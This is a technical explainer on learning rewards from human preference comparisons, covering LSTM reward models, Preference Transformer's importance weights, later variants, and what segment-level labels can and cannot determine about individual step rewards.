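On Lunar Lander, even the skip-connection LSTM's step rewards are no better than the memoryless network's. After undoing the division by 100, they are typically off by nearly 0.9, when the largest possible reward is 2.2. These figures cover only the five of ten training runs with the lowest step-reward error, so they understate the error across all ten. Ranking the runs this way requires the true reward, but most of the bad runs also got stuck at a high return error, which someone without the true reward could have detected.

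Early and colleagues tested how bad labels affect the networks by swapping returns between trajectories in the four tasks in the square. On every measure except the step-reward error on Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels. This is encouraging about careless mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about biases. A swapped label is unrelated to the trajectory's content, whereas a labeller who always overrates endings makes a consistent error that a network with memory can learn.

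### What the hidden state learned

Early and colleagues could plot the hidden state because it contains only two numbers. In the skip-connection LSTM trained on Key, the points for agents with and without the key form separate groups. For Timer, the points lie along a curve that follows time, with a sparse stretch around step 50, when the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward.

They also ran hand-written trajectories through the networks. On Charger, an agent that leaves the charging zone at a good moment earns 44.2, one that leaves too early earns 33.6, and one that stays long after reaching full charge earns 30. The hidden state followed the charge level, and the network captured when more charging stops being worthwhile.

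The reward model failed a similar test on Key. When the agent went straight to the treasure without the key and waited there, the hidden state gradually drifted into the region that normally means the agent has the key. Early and colleagues suspect that their selection of trajectories caused this. They had made sure that many trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but not that any spent a long time there without it, so in the data, time in the treasure zone was a sign of having the key. An agent trained on this reward could learn to skip the key and wait, and a low average error on similar test data wouldn't reveal the problem.

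### Agents trained on the learned rewards

During policy training, the reward network runs alongside the environment, resetting its hidden state at the start of each episode and updating it after every action. It then gives the agent a reward and adds the hidden state to the agent's observation, which makes the reward Markovian from the agent's point of view. Early and colleagues could therefore use standard algorithms. For the tasks in the square, they used a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each available move. For Lunar Lander, they used soft actor-critic, which can handle continuous throttle settings.

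They judged the agents by the true reward. Of the three LSTMs, the skip-connection version produced the best agents. Its agents came closest to the performance of agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander.

On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the LSTMs eventually learned to land and stay on the pad. Only those trained with the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to hover afterwards, earning around 200 points for hovering at their peak, while the others almost never earned any.

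The learned reward differs from the true one in ways that probably help. It is higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where the craft is less likely to sink out of the zone, and slightly negative near the edges of the screen, where an episode can end early. It also gives some reward as the craft rises from the pad. As in Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments, an inaccurate reward can be easier to learn from than the true one.

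But the network supplied both the reward and the hidden state, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped. Early and colleagues suggest that, on Timer, the learned hidden state was easier to use than a raw step count. They didn't train agents on the memoryless network's rewards, so they didn't directly measure how much a history-dependent reward improves the policy.

### From returns to comparisons

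The experiments so far used exact numerical returns from a known reward function. Early and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would differ in form, be scarcer and contain more noise, but they tested only the noise. Form and scarcity may matter more. A return of 44.2 carries far more information than a choice between two clips, and each network trained on thousands of returns, whereas Kim and colleagues had between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset.

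Training on returns also rules out constant shifts in reward, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect. Adding 0.5 to every step reward raises the predicted return of a 100-step trajectory by 50, and the loss penalizes that error.

Another limit is the size of the hidden state. Early and colleagues used a hidden state of two numbers because they knew that two were enough to hold the missing information in every task. Nobody knows how many numbers it would take to model a person's judgement.

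The LSTMs also still give every step equal weight in the segment score. This restricts the score less when rewards depend on history, because a later reward can offset earlier ones. In the earlier example of two robots that fall in the same way, one had earned 3 for good strides and the other 0.6 for poor ones. An importance weight that cuts the strides to a tenth leaves 0.3 and 0.06. An LSTM could get the same totals by deducting an extra 2.7 from the better walker and 0.54 from the worse one at the moment of the fall. The predicted preference would be identical, but the better walker would receive a larger penalty for the same fall.

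Kim and colleagues turned the skip-connection LSTM into a preference model so that they could compare it with Preference Transformer. They rebuilt the network with doubled hidden dimensions and kept its step rewards, but replaced the squared error on returns with the usual cross-entropy loss on preferences. The segment score is still a plain sum, but each step's reward now depends on the hidden state:

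$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t, a_t, h_t)$$

This conversion is possible because the network outputs a reward at every step. The conversion also changes what the hidden state can contain. Early and colleagues' trajectories began at the start of an episode, while Kim and colleagues cut 100-step segments from longer recordings, and their model's reward depends only on steps within the segment. If a robot picked up a key before the segment began, neither the model nor the labeller has a record of it.

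Kim and colleagues also gave the policy less information in their main experiments. It received the LSTM's rewards but saw only the current state of the environment, whereas Early and colleagues had also given their agents the LSTM's hidden state. The LSTM scored low on AntMaze, averaging 24 against Preference Transformer's 49, but these scores reflect its rewards alone and don't show how well Early and colleagues' full method would have done.

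## How Preference Transformer computes rewards and weights

The LSTM reward models use history but still count every step's reward equally. Preference Transformer, the network that Kim and colleagues designed, drops both of the sum model's assumptions. For each step of a segment it produces a reward $\hat r_t$, which depends on everything up to that step, and an importance weight $w_t$, which depends on the whole segment. The segment score is the weighted sum

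$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t w_t^0\, \hat r_t^0\big)}$$

Preference Transformer uses the same labels and cross-entropy loss as the sum model, and only the way its network calculates the rewards and weights is new.

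### One vector for each step

A *transformer* is a neural network that processes a sequence through *attention*. Each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network calculates the weights from what the positions contain. In Preference Transformer, the positions are the segment's states and actions, so a 100-step segment has 200 positions.

States and actions are lists of numbers with different lengths. The network turns each list into a vector of 256 numbers, its *embedding*, by applying a learned linear map and then normalising the result to put the numbers on a common scale. It also adds a learned vector for the position in the segment, so that it can distinguish an early stumble from a late one. The state and action of the same step share this position vector.

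The embeddings then pass through a *causal transformer*, the design used in the GPT language models. "Causal" means that a mask blocks attention to later positions. The output for step $t$ is a vector $x_t$ that can depend only on the states and actions up to step $t$.

Like an LSTM's hidden state, $x_t$ summarises the segment so far. If an agent picked up a key 60 steps ago, though, an LSTM has to preserve that information through 60 updates, while a transformer can attend directly to the step where it happened. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the LSTM's weak results in preference learning to its difficulty with such long-range dependencies. That may be right, but Preference Transformer also has importance weights, which the LSTM lacks, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of better memory.

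### From vectors to rewards and weights

The *preference attention layer* applies three learned linear maps to each $x_t$. These produce a *key* $k_t$ and a *query* $q_t$, each a vector of 256 numbers, and a *value*, which is a single number. In ordinary attention, the value is also a vector and holds the information passed to other positions. Kim and colleagues made it a single number so that they could treat it as the reward $\hat r_t$. The reward depends only on the steps up to $t$, because $x_t$ does.

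The keys and queries determine the weights. The layer takes the inner product of each query with every key, then applies the *softmax* function, which exponentiates these products and divides them by their total:

$$a_{i,t} = \frac{\exp(\langle q_i, k_t\rangle)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} \exp(\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle)}$$

The result $a_{i,t}$ is the attention weight on step $t$ for the query from step $i$. For each query, these weights are positive and add up to 1. This layer has no mask, so an early step can attend to a later one.

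Each query gives an output $z_i = \sum_t a_{i,t}\,\hat r_t$, the average of the rewards weighted by that query's attention. The segment score is the plain average of these outputs, and collecting the terms that belong to each reward turns it into a weighted sum:

$$R(\sigma) = \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_H}{H} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{a_{1,t} + \dots + a_{H,t}}{H}$$

A step's importance weight is therefore the average attention it receives from all the steps, including itself. For a 100-step segment, the layer calculates 10,000 attention values, but the score uses them only as 100 averages, one per step.

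Suppose a robot takes a short stride, then a long one, then stumbles, and the network gives these steps rewards of 1, 4 and −2:

| | Short stride | Long stride | Stumble | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from step 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Attention from step 2 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 2.05 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 1.45 |
| Average (importance weight) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
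| Reward | 1 | 4 | −2 | |

The average of the three outputs is 1.3. Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives the same score, $0.1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 1.3$. If another segment scores 0.3, the predicted probability that a person prefers this one is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. With equal weights, this segment's score would be 1.0 and the probability about 0.67.

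### Rewards depend on the past, weights on the whole segment

If the robot in this example took a steady third step instead of stumbling, the first two rewards would still be 1 and 4. But all three weights could change, because the third step would have a different key, and that key enters the softmax for every query.

This lets Preference Transformer represent the two robots that fall in the same way, one after good strides and the other after poor ones. Suppose each good stride has a reward of 4 and each poor one has a reward of 0.8. While both robots stay upright, all four steps have a weight of 0.25, so the scores are as far apart as in the sum model. If a fall in the last step cuts the weight of each stride to 0.025, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its former size.

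Because the total weight is fixed, the weight that the strides lose goes to the fall, whose weight rises from 0.25 to 0.925. If both segments contain the same fall, the two falls still cancel out. But when a segment with a fall is compared with one where the robot stays upright, the fall counts 3.7 times as much as before. The network can compensate by giving the fall a less negative reward. To lower the score by 1.7, a fall needs a reward of −6.8 at the old weight but only about −1.8 at the new one. The policy later trains on the rewards without the weights, so with the milder reward, a fall subtracts less than half of what a good stride adds.

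Only the last step's reward depends on the entire segment. In principle, a model with equal weights could put the whole score into that reward, set the others to zero, and make the same predictions as Preference Transformer. So importance weights don't let a model with history-dependent rewards express any additional preferences. They may make some preferences easier to learn, and they let the network change how much a stride counts without moving its reward to another step.

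### The score is an average

Kim and colleagues present their formula as a generalisation of the sum model. The two are identical if every weight is 1 and the rewards ignore history. However, the attention layer cannot give every step a weight of 1, because its weights always add up to 1. The closest it can get is a weight of $1/H$ for every step, which makes the score the average reward.

When all segments have the same length, averaging rewards instead of summing them changes only the scale. A network that averages over 100 steps can match the sum model by learning rewards 100 times as large. Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments throughout, so the difference did not affect their predictions.

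The two models make different predictions when segments differ in length. If a robot earns 0.5 at every step, and one segment lasts four steps and the other eight, the sum model scores them 2 and 4 and predicts that 88% of people prefer the longer one. Preference Transformer with equal weights scores both 0.5 and predicts an even split. It also predicts an even split if a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, after three steps in one segment and five in the other, because the average is −1 in both. The sum model predicts that most people prefer the faster robot.

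Averaging therefore introduces a form of duration neglect into the score. Whether this is a flaw depends on the labellers, who may neglect duration themselves. The network could learn to correct for it because the position vectors allow rewards to change during a clip, but only if it is trained on comparisons between clips of different lengths.

Comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined a constant that can be added to every reward. In the sum model, comparisons of clips with different lengths can help determine it. Adding 0.5 to every reward adds 2 to the score of a four-step clip and 4 to that of an eight-step clip, so labels comparing the two can show that the constant is wrong. In Preference Transformer, the same shift raises every score by 0.5, whatever the clip's length, so no prediction changes. Mixing clip lengths would therefore help a sum model avoid the rewards that make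 an agent go back and forth forever, but it would not help Preference Transformer unless something else in the training constrains the constant.

### One label trains both parts

The training data record one choice between the two segments in each pair, with no labels for which steps mattered. Training uses the error in predicting that choice to adjust both the rewards and the weights.

Suppose a person prefers the segment with the long stride and the stumble, which the model had given a 0.73 probability of being preferred. The loss then pushes the segment's score up with a strength of 0.27. In the sum model, every reward in the segment would get the full push, but here each gets a share in proportion to its weight, about 0.03 for the short stride, 0.13 for the long one and 0.11 for the stumble. The loss therefore raises even the stumble's reward, by nearly as much as the long stride's.

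The weights change too. The effect on the score of raising one inner product is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \langle q_i, k_t\rangle} = \frac{1}{H}\, a_{i,t}\,(\hat r_t - z_i)$$

This is positive for steps whose reward is above the query's current output and negative for steps whose reward is below it. After the person chooses the segment, every query's attention weight on the long stride increases and its weight on the stumble decreases. If the person had rejected the segment, the weights would have changed in the opposite directions.

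The two adjustments can reinforce each other. A heavily weighted step gets larger changes to its reward, and a step with an extreme reward gets larger changes to its weight. A chance difference early in training could therefore grow into a high weight on a step that the labeller ignored. Other labels may correct this, but this label cannot, because equal weights with rewards of 0.3, 6 and −2.4 would also give a score of 1.3. So a high weight on a stumble is not by itself evidence that the stumble decided the comparison.

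### Size and training cost

The network in the main experiments is small. One causal layer with four *heads*, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel, is followed by the preference attention layer, which has one head. Kim and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 gradient steps on batches of 256 comparisons. With 1,000 human labels from AntMaze, this took less than 10 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. Training a policy on the resulting rewards took about an hour.

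Labelling most datasets took a person at most 10 minutes, while the large AntMaze mazes and the medium-expert locomotion data took between one and two hours.

Ten thousand batches of 256 make 2.56 million comparisons, so a network with 1,000 labels trains on each one about 2,560 times. A model this flexible could easily memorise them. As standard precautions, Kim and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the network's internal numbers during training, and weight decay, which keeps its parameters small.

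Preference Transformer reports that more layers and more gradient steps can improve the results, but it uses a small model for speed. The model for the Hopper robot's double backflip had three layers and eight heads, and was trained for 100 passes over the data after each of three rounds of 100 labels. The Markovian model in the main experiments was a plain network with two layers of 256 units, much smaller than even the one-layer transformer. Some of the difference between the two could therefore come from size rather than from history or weights.

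### Later architectures

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), whose method learns rewards from users with different preferences, still describes the plain Markovian network as the standard architecture and mentions Preference Transformer as one the method could use instead.

Preference Transformer's rewards depend on history, which some descriptions leave out. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, keeps the weights in its formula but writes each reward as a function of the current state and action only. That formula describes a different model, which could fit the labels in the key-and-treasure task by giving less weight to any treasure that the agent reached without the key. But its reward for reaching the treasure would be the same with or without the key, and the policy trains only on the reward.

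Two variants from 2024 extend what the network has to divide up or estimate:

- Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, split each step's embedding in two and use one half to predict the mean of the reward and the other to predict its variance. They carry labels over from one robot task to another by matching similar trajectories, which produces some wrong labels, and the variance is meant to keep these from distorting the reward.
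- Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, deal with teams of agents. A preference between two team performances has to be divided among the agents as well as the timesteps, so their transformer models dependencies in both directions.

Zhao and colleagues' network, PrefMMT, is a *multimodal* version of Preference Transformer: it treats states and actions as two different kinds of data. Two separate three-layer causal transformers first process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions. Another layer then lets each state attend to the actions so far and each action to the states so far, and the network averages the results into one reward per step. This design is meant to capture how the same action can be good or bad depending on the situation. For example, a smooth, curved arm movement may be better when the object is fragile, while a direct one is fine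 when it is sturdy. Preference Transformer can also relate states to actions, because both are positions in its single sequence, so PrefMMT only changes how easily the network finds these relations.

PrefMMT has no separate importance weights and scores a segment by summing its rewards. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is not really an equal sum, because the attention inside the network has already weighted each reward. But any reward can be written as a smaller reward times a larger weight, and the score is the same however it is split. Unlike Preference Transformer, PrefMMT uses only causal attention, so a fall can't reduce how much the earlier strides count. Any emphasis in PrefMMT is also part of the reward and so reaches the policy, whereas Preference Transformer's weights do not.

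Zhao and colleagues examined four tasks where a policy trained with a rival reward model had scored higher than one trained with PrefMMT. They compared the models' predictions with human labels for 50 unseen pairs of trajectories, and PrefMMT's predictions correlated more strongly with the labels on all four tasks. The sample is small, but this is another case in which the reward model that better predicted human choices did not train the better policy.

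Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, extended PrefMMT for labels from crowds of people who disagree about what makes a good performance. A single model fitted to such labels averages incompatible standards. PrefMoE instead has four *experts*, copies of the layer that combines states and actions, each with its own parameters and its own rewards. A small additional network looks at the whole segment and decides how much each expert counts. If $g_k$ is the share of expert $k$ and $\hat r_t^k$ its reward for step $t$, the reward and the score are

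$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^k, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r_t$$

The shares add up to 1, and a penalty in the loss discourages the network from relying on one expert for everything. With a single expert, PrefMoE is identical to PrefMMT.

These weights apply to experts and are the same for every step of a segment, so they can't emphasise one step over another. They can still reproduce the effect of a fall on the strides before it. One expert could give a good stride a reward of 1 and another could give it 0.1, and a fall anywhere in the segment could shift the weight from the first expert to the second. The better walker's lead would then shrink to a tenth, as it does with importance weights. This is possible because the expert weights depend on the whole segment, so an early step's reward during training can depend on what happens later.

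Yuan and colleagues also held back 10% of the labels and kept the version of the network that predicted them best. This is a sensible guard against memorising, since such models are trained repeatedly on the same comparisons.

Another possible replacement for the causal transformer is a *state-space model*, which carries a hidden state forward like an LSTM but uses a simpler update that lets it process long sequences quickly. *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) uses Mamba, the best-known state-space model, as the policy that chooses actions. As of October 2026, there seems to be no preference model built on a state-space model. The preference attention layer would work unchanged with one, since it needs only one vector per step. But state-space models are useful mainly for their speed on long sequences, and there is little to gain with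 100-step segments because training on them already takes only minutes.

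## What comparisons can reveal about single steps

People compare whole segments, so their choices give a reward model direct evidence about segment scores but only indirect evidence about steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the direct part exact for labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write $R(\tau)$ for the fitted score of a trajectory $\tau$ and $R^*(\tau)$ for its true score. The amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of the true reward then has a lower limit:

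$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}\big[R(\tau) - R^*(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A model that predicts choices almost as well as possible must therefore get the scores almost right, except that it may add the same constant to all of them. How much we can learn about single steps from the scores depends on how freely the model can combine step rewards into a score.

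### One score, several explanations

Suppose a model with importance weights and history-dependent rewards has to give a three-step segment a score of 6. It would score the first step alone at 1 and the first two steps together at 4. Here are two ways to produce the 6:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far | 1 | 4 | 6 | |
| Last-step model: reward | 1 | 4 | 6 | |
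| Last-step model: weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Equal-weight model: reward | 3 | 9 | 6 | |
| Equal-weight model: weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |

The last-step model uses the score so far as each step's reward and puts all the weight on the final step. The equal-weight model sets each reward to three times the latest rise in the score. For every three-step segment, both weighted sums equal the final score, so the two models make identical predictions for every pair and cannot be distinguished with any number of labels. This follows from the weighted-sum formula and is not a published theorem. A softmax can't give the earlier steps a weight of exactly 0, but it can get arbitrarily close.

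The last-step model credits the whole score to step 3, while the equal-weight model credits half of it to step 2. A policy trained on the rewards without the weights would get its highest reward at step 3 from the last-step model and at step 2 from the equal-weight model.

The scores of unfinished segments are also arbitrary if every labelled clip has three steps. Replacing the 1 and the 4 with 5 and 2 changes the equal-weight model's rewards to 15, −9 and 12, but the segment still scores 6.

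Comparisons of shorter clips would settle the scores of 1 and 4 for the one-step and two-step clips, but not how a clip's score is divided among its steps. A model with equal weights and rewards of 1, 7 and 10 gives averages of 1, 4 and 6 for clips of one, two and three steps, exactly the same scores as the last-step model. This ambiguity comes from the weights. An LSTM reward model, which adds up its rewards without weights, would lose nearly all of its freedom if people compared clips of every length, because each reward would be the difference between two known scores.

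In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in whole comparisons. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are $\beta\Delta$ plus a term for habits such as favouring one side of the screen, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value and $\beta$ is how much attention the labeller pays to that pair. Even without the habits, the labels determine only the product $\beta\Delta$. If 60% of people prefer one clip, it may be slightly better in an obvious way or much better in a way that most people miss. Xing shows that a larger network, a prior over rewards or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this. Importance weights create the same difficulty inside each segment, where they multiply individual steps.

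### What overlapping segments add

The sum model has much less freedom, because a step must have the same reward in every segment that contains it. For example, two overlapping clips from a four-step recording might cover steps 1 to 3 and steps 2 to 4. Steps 2 and 3 cancel out when the model compares the clips, so the difference in score is the reward of step 4 minus the reward of step 1. In Preference Transformer, the shared steps don't have to cancel. Step 2 has a history in the first clip but none in the second, so its reward and weight can differ between the two.

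Even when clips from a single recording overlap, comparing them may not determine the individual rewards. If all clips have three steps, one can add 5, −2 and 1 to the rewards repeatedly along the recording. Every clip's score then rises by 4 wherever the clip begins, so no prediction changes, but the individual rewards may be badly wrong. Similar steps at other positions rule this pattern out, because a Markovian reward has to treat them alike. If labellers also see pairs of clips that differ in only one step, each pair gives the difference between two rewards. Enough such pairs to link all the steps would determine every reward up to a shared constant. This too follows from the sum formula.

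Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which aspects of a reward function remain undetermined even with unlimited data of various kinds, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They assume that the reward depends on the current state, the action and the next state, and that labellers compare discounted returns with Bradley–Terry noise. If people compare segments of every possible length, their choices determine the reward of every transition that can happen, including any constant added to all rewards.

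That result assumes more information than any real dataset provides. It allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which nobody would show a labeller, and Skalse and colleagues leave the case of a minimum and maximum clip length to future work. It also relies on exact choice probabilities, which fix the scale of the rewards because a 73% preference and an 88% preference indicate different gaps in value. If labellers always chose the better clip, their labels would reveal only the order of the clips, which is less than noisy labels reveal. A dataset with one label per pair gives only indirect evidence of the probabilities, through similar pairs.

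People can also compare whole episodes from the start. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons allow *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The potential has to be the same in every starting state. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for gripping a can and nothing else, and the potential is 1 while the empty gripper is over the can and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards become:

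| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm arrives over the can | 0 | 0.99 |
| Arm hovers there for one step | 0 | −0.01 |
| Arm moves away without gripping | 0 | −1 |
| Arm grips the can | 1 | 0 |

The shaped reward gives all the credit to the reach and none to the grip, yet the discounted return of every full episode is the same. Comparisons of whole episodes therefore can't show which of the two mattered. This ambiguity doesn't harm policy training. An arm that hovers forever loses the 0.99 gradually through small penalties, and one that moves away loses it at once, so the best behaviour is still to grip the can. The arm may learn to hover if a model moves the reward to the reach without adding the penalties.

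The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that multiplying every return by the same positive factor and adding the same constant is equivalent to potential shaping plus a rescaling of the reward.

Comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine a constant added to every reward, and this ambiguity is less benign. The constant makes no difference if all episodes last equally long or never end, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. But if an episode ends when a robot falls and each upright step earns 0.5, subtracting 1 from every reward makes each upright step earn −0.5, so the robot does best by falling immediately. Comparisons of equal-length clips support both versions equally well. Knox and colleagues report that, with both human and simulated labels, the sum model performed catastrophically in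 tasks where episodes vary in length unless they added a remedy for this problem.

Their regret model avoids this problem in principle. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, it also changes which segments have less regret, so the labels can rule out that constant. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still counts this better identifiability as an advantage of regret over summed reward.

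The sum model gets its precision by assuming that a step counts the same wherever it appears. If people don't judge that way, plentiful data can give a precise but wrong answer. Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best option over each of the others 60% of the time, but choose the middle over the worst 88% of the time because the difference between those two is much easier to see. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But if each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the middle option first, because its clear win over the worst outweighs its narrow loss to the best. A model with adjustable attention could match all three percentages, but it could then no longer determine how much the options are worth.

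### How a label reaches each step

Limits on what the data can determine don't show which of the possible rewards a network will learn. That depends partly on how training adjusts them. Suppose a person chooses segment $\sigma^1$ over $\sigma^0$, and write $\Delta$ for the chosen segment's lead, $R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0)$. The loss for this pair and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}} = -(1-P)$$

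where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the sum model, raising any reward in the chosen segment by 1 raises $\Delta$ by 1, and raising any reward in the rejected segment lowers it by 1. If the model stores a separate reward for each kind of step $x$, the total push on that reward is therefore

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat r(x)} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1-P)\,\big[n_x(\text{chosen}) - n_x(\text{rejected})\big]$$

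where $n_x$ is the number of times $x$ occurs in a segment. The push doesn't depend on where the step occurs or on what happened next to it. Two kinds of step with the same counts in every pair get the same push in every update, so any difference between their rewards stays as it was at the start. They can separate only through segments that contain more of one than of the other.

When the reward model is a neural network, an update to one step also changes the rewards of similar steps. This helps if steps that look alike are similarly important, but it makes a decisive step harder to single out if it looks much like the steps around it, such as when a gripper closes on a can rather than just above it.

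Importance weights replace the equal push with one proportional to each step's weight. Since the weights also change during training, a chance difference between them can grow. Suppose a segment has two steps with a reward of 1 each, but chance has given them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at the start of training. The other segment scores 0, so the model gives this one a 73% chance. Update the rewards once, with a learning rate of 1:

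| | Reward of step 1 | Reward of step 2 | Next change to step 1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person chooses the segment | 1.22 | 1.05 | Up |
| Person rejects the segment | 0.42 | 0.85 | Up |

If the person chooses the segment, step 1 ends up with the higher reward, so a second update in the same direction raises the segment's score by giving step 1 more weight. If the person rejects the segment, step 1 ends up with the lower reward, so giving it more weight lowers the score. The weight on step 1 rises in both cases, even though the label contains no information specific to that step. Other labels can reverse this if the same step also appears in segments with different outcomes. The sum model doesn't have this feedback, because the update to a step's reward depends only on the segment scores.

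The slope of the loss also allows a check on a common complaint about the sum model. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed that its learned rewards were nearly flat within each segment. They blame the loss, which they claim stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. The strength of the push on the lead, $1/(1+e^\Delta)$, contradicts this:

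| Lead of the preferred segment | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the push | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

A small lead for the preferred segment hardly weakens the loss gradient, and no lead reduces it to zero. The claim would fit a hinge loss, whose gradient does become zero at a fixed margin. The gradient here shrinks as the lead grows, but that can't be the main cause of the flat curves either, because Gao and colleagues' own model trains with the same loss and by their account its curves are not flat. Their model takes its importance weights from an expert demonstration.

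The equal push on every step is a better explanation. With only 100 or 200 labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, few comparisons isolate any particular step, so the sum model mostly learns which segments are good. Small differences in reward are enough for this, since a difference of 0.03 per step adds up to 3 over a pair of 100-step segments. If this explanation is right, Gao and colleagues' remedy makes sense, because weights change how the push is divided among the steps.

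### Learned curves on example segments

Kim and colleagues claim that Preference Transformer captures the events that were critical to people's decisions. Their evidence is a plot of the rewards and importance weights on two segments from one of the large AntMaze datasets, along with further example videos. In one segment, the reward rises as the four-legged robot gets closer to the goal, and the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards it. In the other, the reward stays low as the robot struggles to get out of a corner, then drops further when the robot flips over, which is also when the weight spikes.

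The drop in reward at the flip is fairly convincing, since the labellers were instructed to give a fallen robot lower priority. The spikes in weight are harder to interpret, because the robot's movement also changes abruptly during a turn or a flip, and a network might give unusual inputs more weight whether or not the labellers cared about them. Two segments, out of about 2,000 that the labellers compared for this dataset, can't show how often the weight spikes when nothing important happens, or how often it fails to spike when something important does.

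The rising reward also has two possible explanations. The network may have learned that positions near the goal are worth more. But the last-step model's rewards would also rise, because each one is a score for the segment so far, and that score improves as the robot makes progress.

Gao and colleagues view Preference Transformer less favourably. They plot its rewards alongside the sum model's and the benchmark's true reward on example segments from box-close, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm has to put the lid on a box. The sum model's curve is almost flat. Preference Transformer's curve varies more but still differs a lot from the true reward. Gao and colleagues also say its attention weights are hard to interpret because the model learns only from segment-level labels.

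This evidence is also thin, because it consists of illustrative segments from a single task, without an average over the dataset. The task was also hard for both models. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, policies trained with either model succeeded in at most 2% of attempts, although Preference Transformer reached 19% in a separate test with 200 human labels. The curves might look better on a task that Preference Transformer learns more reliably. They also show only the rewards, while the score depends on both rewards and weights. The last-step and equal-weight models predict the same choices, but their reward curves would be very different, and at most one of them could resemble the true reward.

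A proper check of the learned weights needs a case where the right weights are known. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a network called CoDeTr. It has almost the same architecture as Preference Transformer but learns from a numerical score for each sequence of steps instead of from comparisons. Tang and colleagues calculated these scores from the benchmark's true step rewards using their own rules, so the learned weights can be compared with those rules.

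Their Sum rule adds up the step rewards. Their Max rule gives more weight to the highest rewards in a sequence of $n$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t^*\, r_t, \qquad w_t^* = \frac{n\,e^{3 r_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{3 r_{t'}}}$$

For three steps with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the correct weights are 0.12, 0.53 and 2.36, which average 1. CoDeTr's weights also average 1, because it sums the attention each step receives instead of averaging it. A weight of 1 at every step means equal weighting.

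Tang and colleagues plotted the weights for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot scored after every 25 steps. Under the Sum rule, the weights stayed close to 1. Under the Max rule, they peaked where the true reward was highest within each sequence. Under both rules, the predicted rewards were high while the robot moved stably, and they fell when it got into trouble.

This is the best evidence that such a network can find sensible weights on its own. Exact scores don't determine the weights any more than comparisons do, so CoDeTr could have fitted the scores with a strange division of credit. Instead, it apparently learned a simple division, which was also the correct one. But Tang and colleagues judged the match between learned and correct weights by eye, and they report no correlation or average error even though their formula gives an exact target for every weight. Early and colleagues tested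 their LSTM reward models more rigorously by measuring step-reward errors over whole test sets.

CoDeTr also had an easier problem than Preference Transformer. Its sequences were a quarter as long, each was labelled with a number instead of a choice, and a training run of a million steps supplied up to 40,000 of them. The Max rule is a softmax-weighted sum, and the network's final layer computes sums of this kind.

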